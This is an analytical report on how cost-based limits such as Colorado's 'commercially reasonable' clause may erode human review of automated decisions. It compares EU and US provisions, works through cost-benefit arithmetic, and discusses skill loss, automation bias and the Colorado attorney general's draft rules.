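# Cost-based escape clauses and the erosion of human oversight of automated decisions

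## What is a cost-based escape clause in a rule on human review?

A cost-based escape clause releases an organisation from a duty to provide human review of an automated decision when the review would cost too much. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or largely determines through a score, ranking or recommendation. Lenders, employers, insurers, benefits agencies and online platforms use such software for cases that their staff once decided by hand. Legislators in Europe and the United States have responded with rules that let the affected person have a human look at the case. Many of these rules require review only where it is reasonable, proportionate, practicable or feasible, and a cost-based escape clause is a limit of this kind based on expense.

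Suppose an online lender's scoring software turns down a woman for a $5,000 loan. She thinks the software counted an old debt that she has since paid, and she asks the lender to have a person look again. If she lives in Colorado and the refusal comes in 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires the lender to offer her human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The lender could argue that a loan this small does not earn enough to pay someone to read the file. The same legislature's earlier *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required an appeal to allow for human review "if technically feasible", and a lender with one employee able to open a file would struggle to argue that review was infeasible.

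In the European Union, Article 22(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, would give her a right to human intervention, with no mention of cost, if software alone had made the decision. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, she could make the credit bureau that holds the record of the old debt carry out a "reasonable reinvestigation" of that entry, but nobody at the lender would have to reconsider the refusal. If she had applied to a federal loan programme, the agency would owe her human review "when appropriate".

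### Prior review and review on request

Human oversight is any arrangement by which people watch, check, correct or stop an automated system. Human review is one form of it. It can be prior review, in which a person checks the case before the decision takes effect, or review on request, in which a person re-examines the case after the affected person asks.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, draw a related distinction based on cause instead of timing. A human is a gate if no decision can be made without their approval, and a switch if they can stop or change a decision that would otherwise go through. The paper illustrates the difference with a well-known scale of automation. At one level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. These levels are adjacent on the scale, but an absent reviewer has opposite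 effects. With a gate, decisions stop and somebody will notice the backlog, whereas with a switch they go through with no visible sign that the reviewer is missing.

Review on request is cheap because a human reads a file only if the applicant asks. The cost depends on the request rate, the share of adverse decisions for which the affected person asks for review. A lender that refuses 10,000 applicants a year and has a request rate of 2 per cent must read 200 files. Prior review of the same refusals would mean reading all 10,000. The GDPR contains both forms. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) explains that Article 22(1) works as a general prohibition, so a human must ordinarily review the case before the final decision. Where an exception permits full automation, for example because the applicant gave explicit consent, the applicant can obtain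 human intervention afterwards.

Neither form protects her if the reviewer rubber-stamps the system's output, approving it without examining the case. The Colorado General Assembly tried to prevent this by defining what review requires. A reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, must consider the available, relevant primary evidence, and must be trained for the task. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its weaknesses, and the main factors that produced it. The loan applicant therefore needs a reviewer who can reverse the refusal, opens the record of the old debt, and knows that the debt affected the score.

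Authority matters because review bodies often lack it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, gives one example. In 2020 England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

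Colorado's definition adds that the reviewer must not "default to the system output". This requirement is meant to counter automation bias, the tendency of people to follow a system's output even when evidence before them contradicts it. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. The study was small, and the radiologists were using the software to read scans, not hearing complaints about it, but the result still gives reason to doubt that seniority alone makes a reviewer independent.

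Colorado's list does not include time, which the EDPS treats as a condition of any useful intervention. Time also accounts for most of the cost of review, because the main expense is the reviewer's wages. Even a well-trained reviewer with full authority cannot consider much primary evidence in two minutes per file. Pressure to cut costs can therefore shorten the review as well as eliminate it.

### Where cost enters a rule

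Cost enters a rule most visibly through wording that limits the duty itself, such as "commercially reasonable" or "where practicable". Even when an applicant qualifies for human review, the organisation may refuse because of what providing it would involve.

Cost can also affect which decisions a rule covers. Legislators who think reviewing every small decision would be ruinously expensive can exclude small decisions. The Colorado General Assembly limited its 2026 act to software that "materially influences" a consequential decision, and excluded low-stakes and routine decisions along with all content moderation. The act does not entitle applicants to review of an excluded decision, even if review would be commercially reasonable.

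Definitions of this sort also let organisations choose how to arrange their work. Under M-25-21, the US government's memorandum on agency use of AI, agencies must offer human review only for "high-impact" uses, in which a system's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), by the director of the Office of Personnel Management, applies that test to hiring. In Kupor's view, software that screens résumés typically falls outside the category if an official independently reviews the underlying record and bases the decision on it. If officials in practice approve the output without such a review, the use is high-impact, whatever the procedure is called. An agency can therefore avoid the duty to offer review on request by having officials do a real review beforehand, but not by having them merely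 sign off, though enforcing that limit depends on someone checking the agency's files. Kupor insisted, however, that applicants found ineligible keep existing routes to reconsideration.

The GDPR has the same structure, because Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. European regulators' guidelines require that the human involved have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision. But Levitina points out that a company that adds a human to the process may conclude that Article 22 no longer applies and tell the applicant nothing about the software. The applicant then has little chance of discovering a breach.

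Exemptions for small organisations depend on who makes a decision rather than on what is decided. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to handle users' complaints with qualified staff, but it exempts most micro and small enterprises. In 2024, Colorado's legislature excused certain deployers (organisations that use an automated system to make decisions about people) with fewer than fifty full-time employees from impact assessments and risk programmes, but not from providing the appeal. The state's 2026 act defines a deployer without regard to size, so a small lender's best argument is now that review is not commercially reasonable for a firm like itself.

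Finally, a rule can let the organisation refuse particular requests. Article 12(5) of the GDPR lets a company charge a fee or refuse to act when a person's requests are "manifestly unfounded or excessive". This limit is meant to prevent abuse of the right, and it does not apply to a first, well-founded request, however expensive that request is to answer.

### Feasible, reasonable and proportionate

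"Feasible", "practicable", "reasonable" and "proportionate" each call for a different comparison, though drafters sometimes use them interchangeably. Feasibility compares the review with the means available and gives a yes or no answer, so expense matters only if it makes the review impossible. "Practicable" is similar but leaves more room for the circumstances. Reasonableness compares the organisation's conduct with that of a sensible organisation in the same position. Adding "commercially" narrows the comparison to sensible businesses, which must consider revenue and competitors. Proportionality requires the burden to match the size of the risk or benefit at stake, so it also takes account of what the applicant stands to gain or lose.

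The tests can lead to very different results, as some invented figures show. Suppose a review costs the lender $30, one review in ten leads to a reversal, and a wrongly refused loan would have earned the lender $150. The lender's expected gain from a review is $15, so on the narrowest commercial reading it need not review. But suppose a wrong refusal also costs the applicant $900, because she must borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. Her expected benefit is $90, three times the cost of the review, so a proportionality test favours review. The review is feasible in either case. A court could read "commercially reasonable" more generously, by looking to good practice among lenders or to the seriousness of the decision. The Colorado General Assembly defined seventeen terms in the 2026 act, but "commercially reasonable" is not one of them.

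Under all three tests, the organisation that receives the request judges it first, but the rules differ in what happens next. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the 2026 act, which gives applicants no new right to sue. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be cured, the lender first gets a notice and sixty days to fix it, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The Colorado General Assembly budgeted $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming that the state's law department would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. A lender that decides doubtful cases in its own favour is unlikely to have those decisions reviewed soon. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a company that calls a request excessive must prove that it is.

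Under M-25-21, a federal agency's chief AI officer may also waive a safeguard for a specific system after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must renew the finding each year, and the agency must publish a summary. A new provision in Homeland Security's own directive goes further and lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its list of prohibited uses (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*).

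### The wording side by side

The table sets out the operative words of eight provisions. One of them, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, concerns the design of high-risk systems and gives the affected person no right to a review.

| Provision | Words that create the duty | Words that limit it | Cost limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado General Assembly, 2024 act | appeal must "allow for human review" | "if technically feasible" | No, feasibility only |
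| Colorado General Assembly, 2026 act | "meaningful human review and reconsideration" | "to the extent commercially reasonable" | Yes, on the duty itself |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | "the right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller" | None in the paragraph | No |
| GDPR, Article 12(5) | Governs requests made under Article 22, among others | "manifestly unfounded or excessive" | Only for abusive requests |
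| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | "appropriately qualified staff" must supervise decisions on complaints, which may not be "solely" automated | None in the paragraph | No, but Article 19 exempts most small platforms |
| AI Act, Article 14 | "effectively overseen by natural persons" | "commensurate with the risks"; "as appropriate and proportionate" | Indirect, through proportionality |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act, section 611 | "shall, free of charge, conduct a reasonable reinvestigation" | "reasonable"; agency may stop if the dispute is "frivolous or irrelevant" | Indirect, through "reasonable"; no human reviewer specified |
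| Memorandum M-25-21, section 4(b) | "timely human review and a chance to appeal any negative impacts" | "when appropriate" | Not stated, but open to one |

Only Colorado's 2026 act explicitly ties human review to commercial cost. The federal phrase "when appropriate" may prove looser because it includes no comparison, so an agency could decide whether review is appropriate based on cost, urgency or the existence of another appeal.

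### Clause or cost?

If human review declines in some field over the years, one explanation is that the escape clause caused the decline. A lender can stop reviewing decisions under wording such as "commercially reasonable", and would otherwise have continued. The rival explanation is that cost causes the decline whatever the law says. An organisation with a million decisions and a fixed budget will economise under any wording. If the law doesn't let it refuse reviews, it will spend less time on each file, redesign the process to fall outside the legal definition, or make the request form hard to find.

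If the clause causes human review to decline, review should hold up better under Article 22(3) than under a rule with a cost limit, for similar decisions at similar cost, and changing a rule's wording should change practice. If cost causes the decline, review should decline under both kinds of rule and differ mainly in form, with open refusals where a clause permits them and rubber-stamping where none does. Both may also contribute, with cost giving organizations a reason to avoid review and the clause making it lawful to do so.

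A cost limit may also not reduce the amount of human review. The argument for a limit is that trained reviewers are scarce, and an unlimited duty makes them spend time on trivial cases that they need for serious ones. A lender that must review every refusal of a $200 loan has less time for mortgages. A cost limit can even expand the duty, because review that was too expensive last year becomes commercially reasonable once better tools make files quicker to read.

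Distinguishing these possibilities requires data on request rates, time per case, and the reversal rate, which is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes. The reversal rate is the hardest to interpret because it falls both when the software improves and when reviewers stop checking. Comparisons between rules are also rough, since a privacy right in Europe and a credit dispute in the United States differ in much more than a cost clause. Colorado's 2026 act, which contains the purest example of such a clause, applies only to decisions made from 1 January 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how it works in practice.

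## How could a cost test reduce human review over time?

Without records from Colorado, the case for erosion has to begin with arithmetic. Written as a formula, a cost test obliges a deployer to provide a review when

p × d × h ≥ c

Here p is the chance that the decision is wrong, d is the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong decision, h is the harm from a wrong decision, and c is the cost of one review. The formula is one natural way to read a duty that expense can limit, although Colorado's act contains no such formula. American judges have had a very similar one since 1947.

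### From a drifting barge to a refused loan

Judge Learned Hand set out a cost test in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944, a row of barges broke loose in New York harbour after men from a tug had adjusted their lines. One barge, the Anna C, drifted against a tanker. The tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and had not returned, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

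Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept a man on the barge. He said this depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner was liable if B was less than P times L. Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in a crowded wartime harbour. He accepted that this duty had limits, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison".

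Hand's algebra has no d, but his reasoning considers whether the attendant's presence would have made a difference. He thought the tug's men would have ignored any protest from the attendant about the lines, so he did not count the man's absence against the owner for the collision. He did count it for the sinking, because an attendant who saw the leak would have called for help, and the tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. By this reasoning, leaving out a reviewer who has no power to reverse a refusal does no harm, since he could no more change the outcome than the attendant could by protesting about the lines.

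An escape clause differs from *Carroll Towing* in who does the weighing. Hand applied his formula after the loss, as a judge, and counted the damage that a loose barge does to other vessels. A deployer applies the clause beforehand, to itself. (US law on government benefits has a balancing test of its own, from *Mathews v. Eldridge*.)

In a hypothetical example, a lender's software has wrongly refused 20 per cent of the applicants who ask for human review. Each wrong refusal costs the applicant $500, a review costs $30, and the reviewer corrects half of the wrong refusals she sees. A review is therefore worth 0.20 × 0.5 × $500 = $50, which is more than it costs, so the lender must provide it. A better version of the software then lowers the error rate among these applicants to 8 per cent, which makes a review worth only $20, and the duty lapses. If 20,000 people ask for review each year,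 the software is still wrong about 1,600 of them, and a reviewer would have corrected 800 of those refusals.

There is a good case for this outcome, since the reviews would have cost $600,000 and saved applicants $400,000. Applicants as a group are also better off than before. The old software made 4,000 mistakes among those who asked for review, and reviewers left 2,000 of them uncorrected, whereas the new software makes 1,600 with no review. But the lender keeps the $600,000 while the 800 people bear the $400,000, and nothing in the test makes the lender compensate them.

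On the narrowest commercial reading, h is only the lender's own gain from a correction, say $50. A review was then worth only $5 even when the software was wrong a fifth of the time, so the lender never had a duty to provide reviews, even at the start.

### What one case leaves out

An average p doesn't show where errors cluster. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 people have paid off an old debt that the software reads as unpaid, and it wrongly refuses 800 of them. A review is worth $200 on average for these applicants, but only about $10.50 for the other 19,000, who suffer the remaining 800 errors. By reviewing only the applicants with old debts, the lender would spend $30,000 and correct 400 refusals, which is worth $200,000 to the people concerned. The cost test works best in cases like this because it sends scarce reviewers where they do the most good. But the lender has to know about the fault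 before it can pick out the group, and it may only be able to find the fault by having people read files.

The formula omits the value of that discovery. Suppose one review in a thousand exposes a fault that nobody knew about, and repairing it spares 400 later applicants a wrong refusal. That chance is worth 0.001 × 400 × $500 = $200 per review, ten times the $20 benefit in the formula. The $200 doesn't appear in any single applicant's case because the benefit goes to people who have not applied yet. The figure falls quickly as reviews accumulate, since the tenth reviewer to find the same fault adds nothing. It is therefore a stronger argument for always reviewing a sample of cases than for reviewing everyone who asks.

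### How one cut can justify the next

When the duty lapses because the software makes fewer mistakes, the test is working as intended. For a more troubling kind of erosion to occur, less review now would have to change d, c or the lender's estimate of p so that less review still appears justified later. This feedback could arise in several ways, some more convincing than others.

The weakest way is the one people probably notice first, which is that cheaper automation makes a human reviewer look expensive. If the cost of an automated decision falls from $3 to 3 cents, a $30 review goes from ten times the cost of the decision to a thousand times. But nothing in the formula has changed, so a lender that applies it correctly must still provide the review. Only someone who judges the cost of a review against the cost of the rest of the process would think otherwise. And if better tools halve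 the cost of a review to $15, the lender must provide one again even at an error rate of 8 per cent.

Growth in volume weakens review more, though again not through the formula itself, since ten times as many requests cost ten times as much to review and yield ten times the benefit. The problem arises when the number of reviewers stays the same. Four reviewers with 100,000 working minutes each can spend twenty minutes on each of 20,000 requests, but only two minutes on each of 200,000. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for deploying AI agents across organisations, calls this "oversight saturation". Agents act faster than their overseers can follow, repeated requests for approval tire people out, and review becomes reflexive, which lowers d in the formula.

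Loss of skill is the best-supported step. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less ready they are when they have to intervene. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents, and *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes the result as a vicious cycle. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, adds that each act of delegation may be reasonable and even efficient, while together they destroy the skill. A cost test that looks at one case at a time could allow the same cumulative loss.

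*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that decides how much human checking skill to maintain alongside an automated checker. The better the checker, the less extra human skill adds while the checker is working, so the organisation maintains less of it. In the paper's numerical example, moving from the least to the most informative checker raises the share of errors caught from 86.8 to 99.3 per cent. But the organisation then has staff do no routine practice, and when the checker first fails, they catch 21.5 per cent of errors instead of 75.0 per cent. The managers in the model foresee this loss of skill and accept it because that is cheaper than maintaining the skill.

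An appeal is more like the breakdown than an ordinary working day, because the applicant claims the software is wrong and the reviewer must find the error without relying on it. However, the model's result may not hold for tools that make expert interpretation more valuable. In the model, the organisation also starts rebuilding as soon as the checker fails, which narrows the gap to 6 percentage points within ten periods. A lender whose reviewers approve everything gets no such signal to start rebuilding.

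Evidence from real workplaces points the same way but is less conclusive. Gan and Gan cite a colonoscopy study conducted in several centres. Doctors working without AI found adenomas (growths that can turn cancerous) in 28.4 per cent of procedures before AI assistance was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in effort or in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop. Gan and Gan say no existing evidence isolates the mechanism.

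Organisations can also prevent the loss of skill if someone makes them pay for practice. To keep active status, American nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter. Airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the preceding 90 days. In the model, keeping enough skill to catch half of all errors during any breakdown adds about 15 per cent to the organisation's costs with the best checker and nothing with the two weaker ones.

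Skill loss creates feedback in the formula because it raises the cost of a review, c, and lowers the share of wrong refusals that reviewers correct, d. Suppose the invented lender's software is wrong 15 per cent of the time. A review is worth $37.50, which is more than it costs, so the lender must provide it. Then experienced reviewers leave. Their replacements correct 40 per cent of wrong refusals instead of half, and they work slowly enough that a review costs $40. A review is now worth only $30, so the lender no longer has to provide it, even though the software's error rate hasn't changed.

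Procedural obstacles can have a similar effect. A lender that hides the request form, or demands a posted letter within ten days, will get fewer requests, and its managers may conclude that few people want a review. The request rate is not in the formula, but it affects the cost per case. A review team that costs $600,000 a year and handles 20,000 requests costs $30 a review. With 5,000 requests, the same team costs $120 a review, and the lender can say that review has become unaffordable. It could shrink the team instead, but it would lose experienced people. However, if only the applicants with the strongest cases persist, p rises among those who ask, and each review is worth more. The net effect depends on whether the obstacles deter people with weak cases or people with little time.

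The reversal rate equals the share of refusals that are wrong (p) times the share of those errors that reviewers catch (d), and it can mislead even an honest lender. If 20 per cent of refusals are wrong and reviewers catch half of them, they reverse 10 per cent of refusals. If they start rubber-stamping and catch only a tenth of the errors, they reverse 2 per cent. A manager who still believes that reviewers catch half the errors will infer that the software is wrong only 4 per cent of the time, and will value a review at $10, although a proper review would still be worth $50. If the manager then ended review, the lender would lose the only figures that could have exposed the mistake. Experiments on automation bias give a rough idea of how often reviewers accept wrong outputs, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that saturation can set in long before any visible failure.

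### When common practice becomes the standard

Once many lenders have cut back in these ways, a lender can argue that review is not commercially reasonable because hardly anyone in the business provides it.

American law has a well-known answer, also from Learned Hand, in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had each lost a coal barge in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. Neither had a working radio receiver, so their masters missed an evening forecast that would have sent them into shelter. Whitney's case brief for economics students, *The T.J. Hooper*, reproduces Hand's finding that "one line alone" supplied its tugs with radios. Hand held the tugs liable anyway, writing that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" and that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

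That is good authority against treating common practice as conclusive, and courts still rely on it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in 2002 that industry custom is only some evidence of what is reasonable, because an entire industry may be negligent. But this rule protects human review less than it first appears to. Hand found that the tug trade had no settled custom on radios, so he did not need the broader principle to decide the case. The First Circuit, in New England, warned in 1996 that courts should not, without good reason, find that a whole trade has lagged behind. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand himself left open whether custom should decide if a barge needs an attendant at night.

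*Hooper* was also an easier case. A radio was a new device that a tug owner could buy cheaply, whereas a human reviewer is an old and costly precaution that an industry is giving up. A judge may be more reluctant to order an industry to rehire reviewers. And the principle helps only if a case reaches a judge, which under Colorado's 2026 act depends on the attorney general.

Even when cases reach judges, there is some reason to expect the judges to defer to organisations. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that organisations help to shape the law that is supposed to bind them, a process she called legal endogeneity and described in her book *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016). The process starts with an ambiguous statute. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred covered employers from discriminating but did not specify what offices or procedures they should set up. Employers created equal-opportunity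 offices, grievance procedures and written policies, which spread from firm to firm until they seemed a normal part of being a law-abiding employer. Lawyers then told clients that these structures offered protection, and made the same argument in court. Eventually judges began to treat the existence of a structure as evidence of compliance, whether or not it worked.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, in *When organizations rule* (2011), tested the theory on a representative sample of federal employment discrimination opinions from the first thirty-five years of the Act. Judges deferred to such structures more as the structures became more common, and were especially likely to defer when they had to judge something they could not observe, such as an employer's intent. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) extended the analysis in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* and found that employers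 were much more likely to win when the judge relied on a structure without examining it. The association was strongest in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. This correlation does not prove that deference decided the cases, since a judge who already favours the employer may cite its grievance procedure as a convenient reason.

Human review seems open to the same treatment. Outsiders can see a lender's appeals team, training records and policy against defaulting to the system's output, but not whether a reviewer thought about a file. Lenders could also agree among themselves on when review is worth paying for, and a regulator could then adopt their answer. This argument extends the theory from employment discrimination to automated decisions, where nobody has tested it. However, *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) points out that this managerial version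 of compliance is not always harmful, and *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) treats the conditions under which symbolic structures become effective as an open question. Krieger and colleagues cite research that offers one answer, which is that structures increased the number of women and minority managers where employers had concrete goals and somebody held them to account.

### A model in which the standard collapses

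Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, models mathematically how a legal standard and a market could weaken each other. The model covers contracts, not statutory rights. A firm sells human back-up for an AI system, and clients cannot tell whether its staff can catch the system's errors. To convince them, the firm promises to pay a multiple m of the client's loss if the back-up fails. Only a capable firm can afford to make a large promise, so a large promise is evidence of capability, provided that courts will enforce it.

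English courts enforce a payment out of proportion to the loss only if it protects a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that they will recognise human capability as such an interest only in cases where a promise of the expected size would in fact distinguish capable firms from the rest. The multiple that courts enforce therefore depends on the multiple that everyone expects them to enforce:

next m = 1 + λ × F(m)

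F(m) is the share of cases in which a promise worth m times the loss would distinguish the capable firms, and λ is the most that courts will add to plain compensation. Bauer sets λ at 3 for England. If people expect courts to enforce twice the loss, F is 46 per cent, the next value of m is 2.38, and expectations keep rising until they reach 4. If people expect 1.6 times the loss, m falls to about 1.23 and then to 1, which is plain compensation. At that point no promise is informative and no client pays for human capability. Expectations rise if they start above 1.77 and fall if they start below it.

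A temporary shock can push the market past that threshold permanently. If insurers withdraw cover for three periods, so that firms can credibly promise only 1.5 times the loss, m is still at 1 thirty periods after cover returns. A shock that lasts one period has no lasting effect.

The mathematics is sound, and a computer has checked the proof that a market below the line stays there, but the inputs are doubtful. Bauer says that no decided case supports the assumption about when courts recognise the interest. The value of λ comes from one line of English litigation, in which courts upheld a default interest rate four times the standard rate. If the highest enforceable multiple is 3 instead of 4, the favourable outcome only just exists, and below 2.95 it disappears, leaving plain compensation as the only equilibrium. The favourable outcome also requires parties to write the largest permitted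 multiple into every contract and courts to enforce it in full whenever they recognise the interest. If courts enforced only the multiple that people expected, the favourable outcome would disappear for any realistic mix of cases.

For the United States, Bauer sets λ at zero because American contract law does not recognise the interest. The model therefore has no higher standard there for a shock to destroy, and it makes no prediction for Colorado. It also contains no cost clause, request rate or reversal rate. (Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm, which the paper discloses.) The possibility of two self-sustaining outcomes does carry over by analogy. If a regulator judges reasonableness by what most lenders do, widespread review and almost no review could each sustain itself, and a few years of tight budgets might move an industry from one to the other.

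### Signs of erosion

Five figures would help distinguish erosion from ordinary improvement, but only alongside an independent estimate of how often the software is wrong. An auditor could get this estimate by having experienced staff re-examine a random sample of decisions, including uncontested ones. Gan and Gan also propose detection tests, which compare how well people find errors with and without the automated aid and can expose automation bias.

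| Sign | What would point to erosion | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Request rate | It falls after the deployer makes asking harder, while audits find as many errors as before | It falls along with audited errors, and the procedure is as easy as it was |
| Reversal rate | It falls while the audited error rate holds steady | It falls at about the same pace as the audited error rate |
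| Minutes per review | They fall as volume grows, and reviewers miss more errors in tests | They fall after better tools arrive, and reviewers do as well in tests |
| Number of reviewers | It falls faster than the number of wrong decisions, and experienced staff leave first | It follows the number of wrong decisions, up as well as down |
| Share of decisions covered | It shrinks while error rates and harm stay the same | It grows when review becomes cheaper or errors become more common |

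None of the five is reliable alone. The most informative observation would be whether review returns when conditions reverse. If a faulty update raises p from 8 per cent back to 20, a sound cost test brings review back, but a lender that has dismissed its reviewers and stopped measuring errors may not notice the increase.

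## How did "commercially reasonable" enter Colorado's law, and how is it being read?

Colorado's legislature has created a right to human review twice, and it repealed the first version before anyone could use it. The 2024 act, which allowed an appeal to a human "if technically feasible", was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June, according to the compliance vendor GLACIS (2026). Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that they tried to amend it over two years and three legislative sessions. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026, and the US Justice Department intervened some weeks later, according to the certification company AI CERTs.

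Governor Jared Polis had convened a working group, which drafted a slimmer replacement. ArcaMax quotes members from business and consumer organisations. Loren Furman, head of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, wanted the group to stay aligned as others proposed amendments. Marissa Molina of the Community Economic Defense Project called the framework "real progress toward fairer technology accountability". Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes a notice that would explain how to request "a meaningful human review or reconsideration".

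Senators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May 2026, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The bill history, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists six amendments and final votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Neither the act nor the bill history gives a reason for limiting human review to what is commercially reasonable.

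### The two acts compared

| | 2024 act (repealed) | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in it | Software whose output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
| What the person can request | An appeal | "Meaningful human review and reconsideration" |
| Condition | Human review "if technically feasible" | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
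| If the condition is not met | An appeal without a human | Correction of personal data only |
| Other exception | No appeal if it would be against the person's interest, for example because delay could endanger life | None of this kind |
| What the reviewer must do | Not specified | Consider primary evidence, understand the output, not default to it |
| Duties before anyone complains | Reasonable care against discrimination, a risk programme, annual impact assessments | Notice that the software is in use; records for three years |

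In the 2024 act, "if technically feasible" applied only to the human part of the appeal. A lender that could not feasibly have a person look at the file still owed the applicant an appeal, perhaps a second run of the software. In the 2026 act, "commercially reasonable" limits the whole opportunity for review and reconsideration. If review is not commercially reasonable, the applicant is left with the right to correct inaccurate data, which does not cover opinions, predictions or scores.

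The 2026 act improves on the 2024 act by defining human review. Without a definition, a company could have argued that it complied by having an untrained employee glance at the screen and confirm the refusal. That argument would plainly fail under the 2026 act. However, the definition also makes the cost limit easier to invoke, because having a trained person read the primary evidence costs more than a glance at the screen, and a more expensive review is easier to call commercially unreasonable.

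"To the extent" may also help applicants more than "if" would, because it allows for degrees of review. A lender that cannot justify an hour-long review may still have to provide a ten-minute one.

The repeal also removed the 2024 act's annual impact assessments. These might have shown how often the software was wrong even when nobody complained, and a cost test is hard to apply honestly without that error rate. Under the 2026 act, deployers learn of errors largely through their own monitoring and from people who ask for review.

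Some organisations do not need the cost limit. The legislature treats insurers subject to the state's separate rules on algorithms as already compliant in their insurance business. It also exempted most organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, except in their employment decisions.

### The attorney general's August draft

The legislature told the attorney general, Phil Weiser, to adopt rules on the new rights by 1 January 2027. His department filed a first draft on 11 August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*. Rule 7.7 of the draft names seven factors for deciding how far review is commercially reasonable:

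- the type of review required
- the magnitude of the harm
- whether the outcome can be reversed
- the value of reviewing the available primary evidence
- the deployer's size and capacity
- the marginal cost and technical feasibility of the review
- the availability of qualified reviewers

No single factor decides the matter. The list includes harm to the consumer, which rules out the narrowest commercial reading, that a lender need only count its own gain from correcting a mistake. The woman refused a $5,000 loan because of a debt she had already repaid suffered moderate harm and may be able to borrow elsewhere. But her evidence takes little effort to review and could easily change the result, so a large lender would have trouble showing that it could not afford the review.

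Because the draft uses marginal cost, a lender also could not discourage requests and then cite the higher average cost per review as a reason to stop reviewing. The last factor is less protective. A lender that has dismissed its experienced reviewers could cite a shortage of qualified people, because the draft does not distinguish a shortage in the labour market from one that the deployer created.

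The seven factors do not include industry custom, though it appears elsewhere in the draft. Rule 7.5 requires a company to check the identity of a person making a request by a "commercially reasonable" method, and the company probably complies if it does what most similar businesses do. The department included no such provision for human review. A lender could still mention that its competitors offer no review, but under the August text that would be one argument about the factors rather than a near-complete defence.

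The deployer must prove with specific evidence that review is not commercially reasonable. Where an adverse outcome is "a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need", the draft presumes that review is reasonable. The deployer can rebut this only by showing that review is technically or financially impossible, or that it could not change the outcome. For these most serious cases, the draft restores something close to the 2024 act's feasibility test.

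The department illustrates the presumption with a property company that uses software to decide which low-income tenants may renew their leases. The software counts several rule violations against one tenant, but investigators had cleared the tenant of some of them. The software has no information about the investigations, so running it again would not help, and a person must consider the tenant's evidence. Because housing is a basic need, the company must provide this review unless it can rebut the presumption.

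In a second version, the tenant's data are correct and the record is spotless, which suggests the software malfunctioned. The reviewer must then consider an audit of the software. If the audit finds a fault the company cannot effectively correct, a person must decide the case from scratch using the primary evidence. This could be far more expensive than reading a file, though finding the fault could spare many other tenants the same error.

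In a third example, a shopper applies for a store credit card at the checkout and is refused. The reviewer checks that the software worked, sees that the shopper's credit score was below the card's threshold, and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. This appears inconsistent with the act, which defines meaningful review as considering relevant, available primary evidence. Cost could thus reduce what a reviewer examines even if the company never refuses anyone a review.

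The woman with the repaid debt might do better to ask for a correction first. If the lender got the record from someone else and has no documents to support it, her own statement that the record is wrong would be enough to establish the error under Rule 7.4. She could then have the lender repeat the decision process with the corrected data under Rule 7.7. That rule does not require a human to make the new decision, so it protects her against a factual mistake but not against flaws in how the software evaluates the data.

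### Who reviews, how fast, and what remains on file

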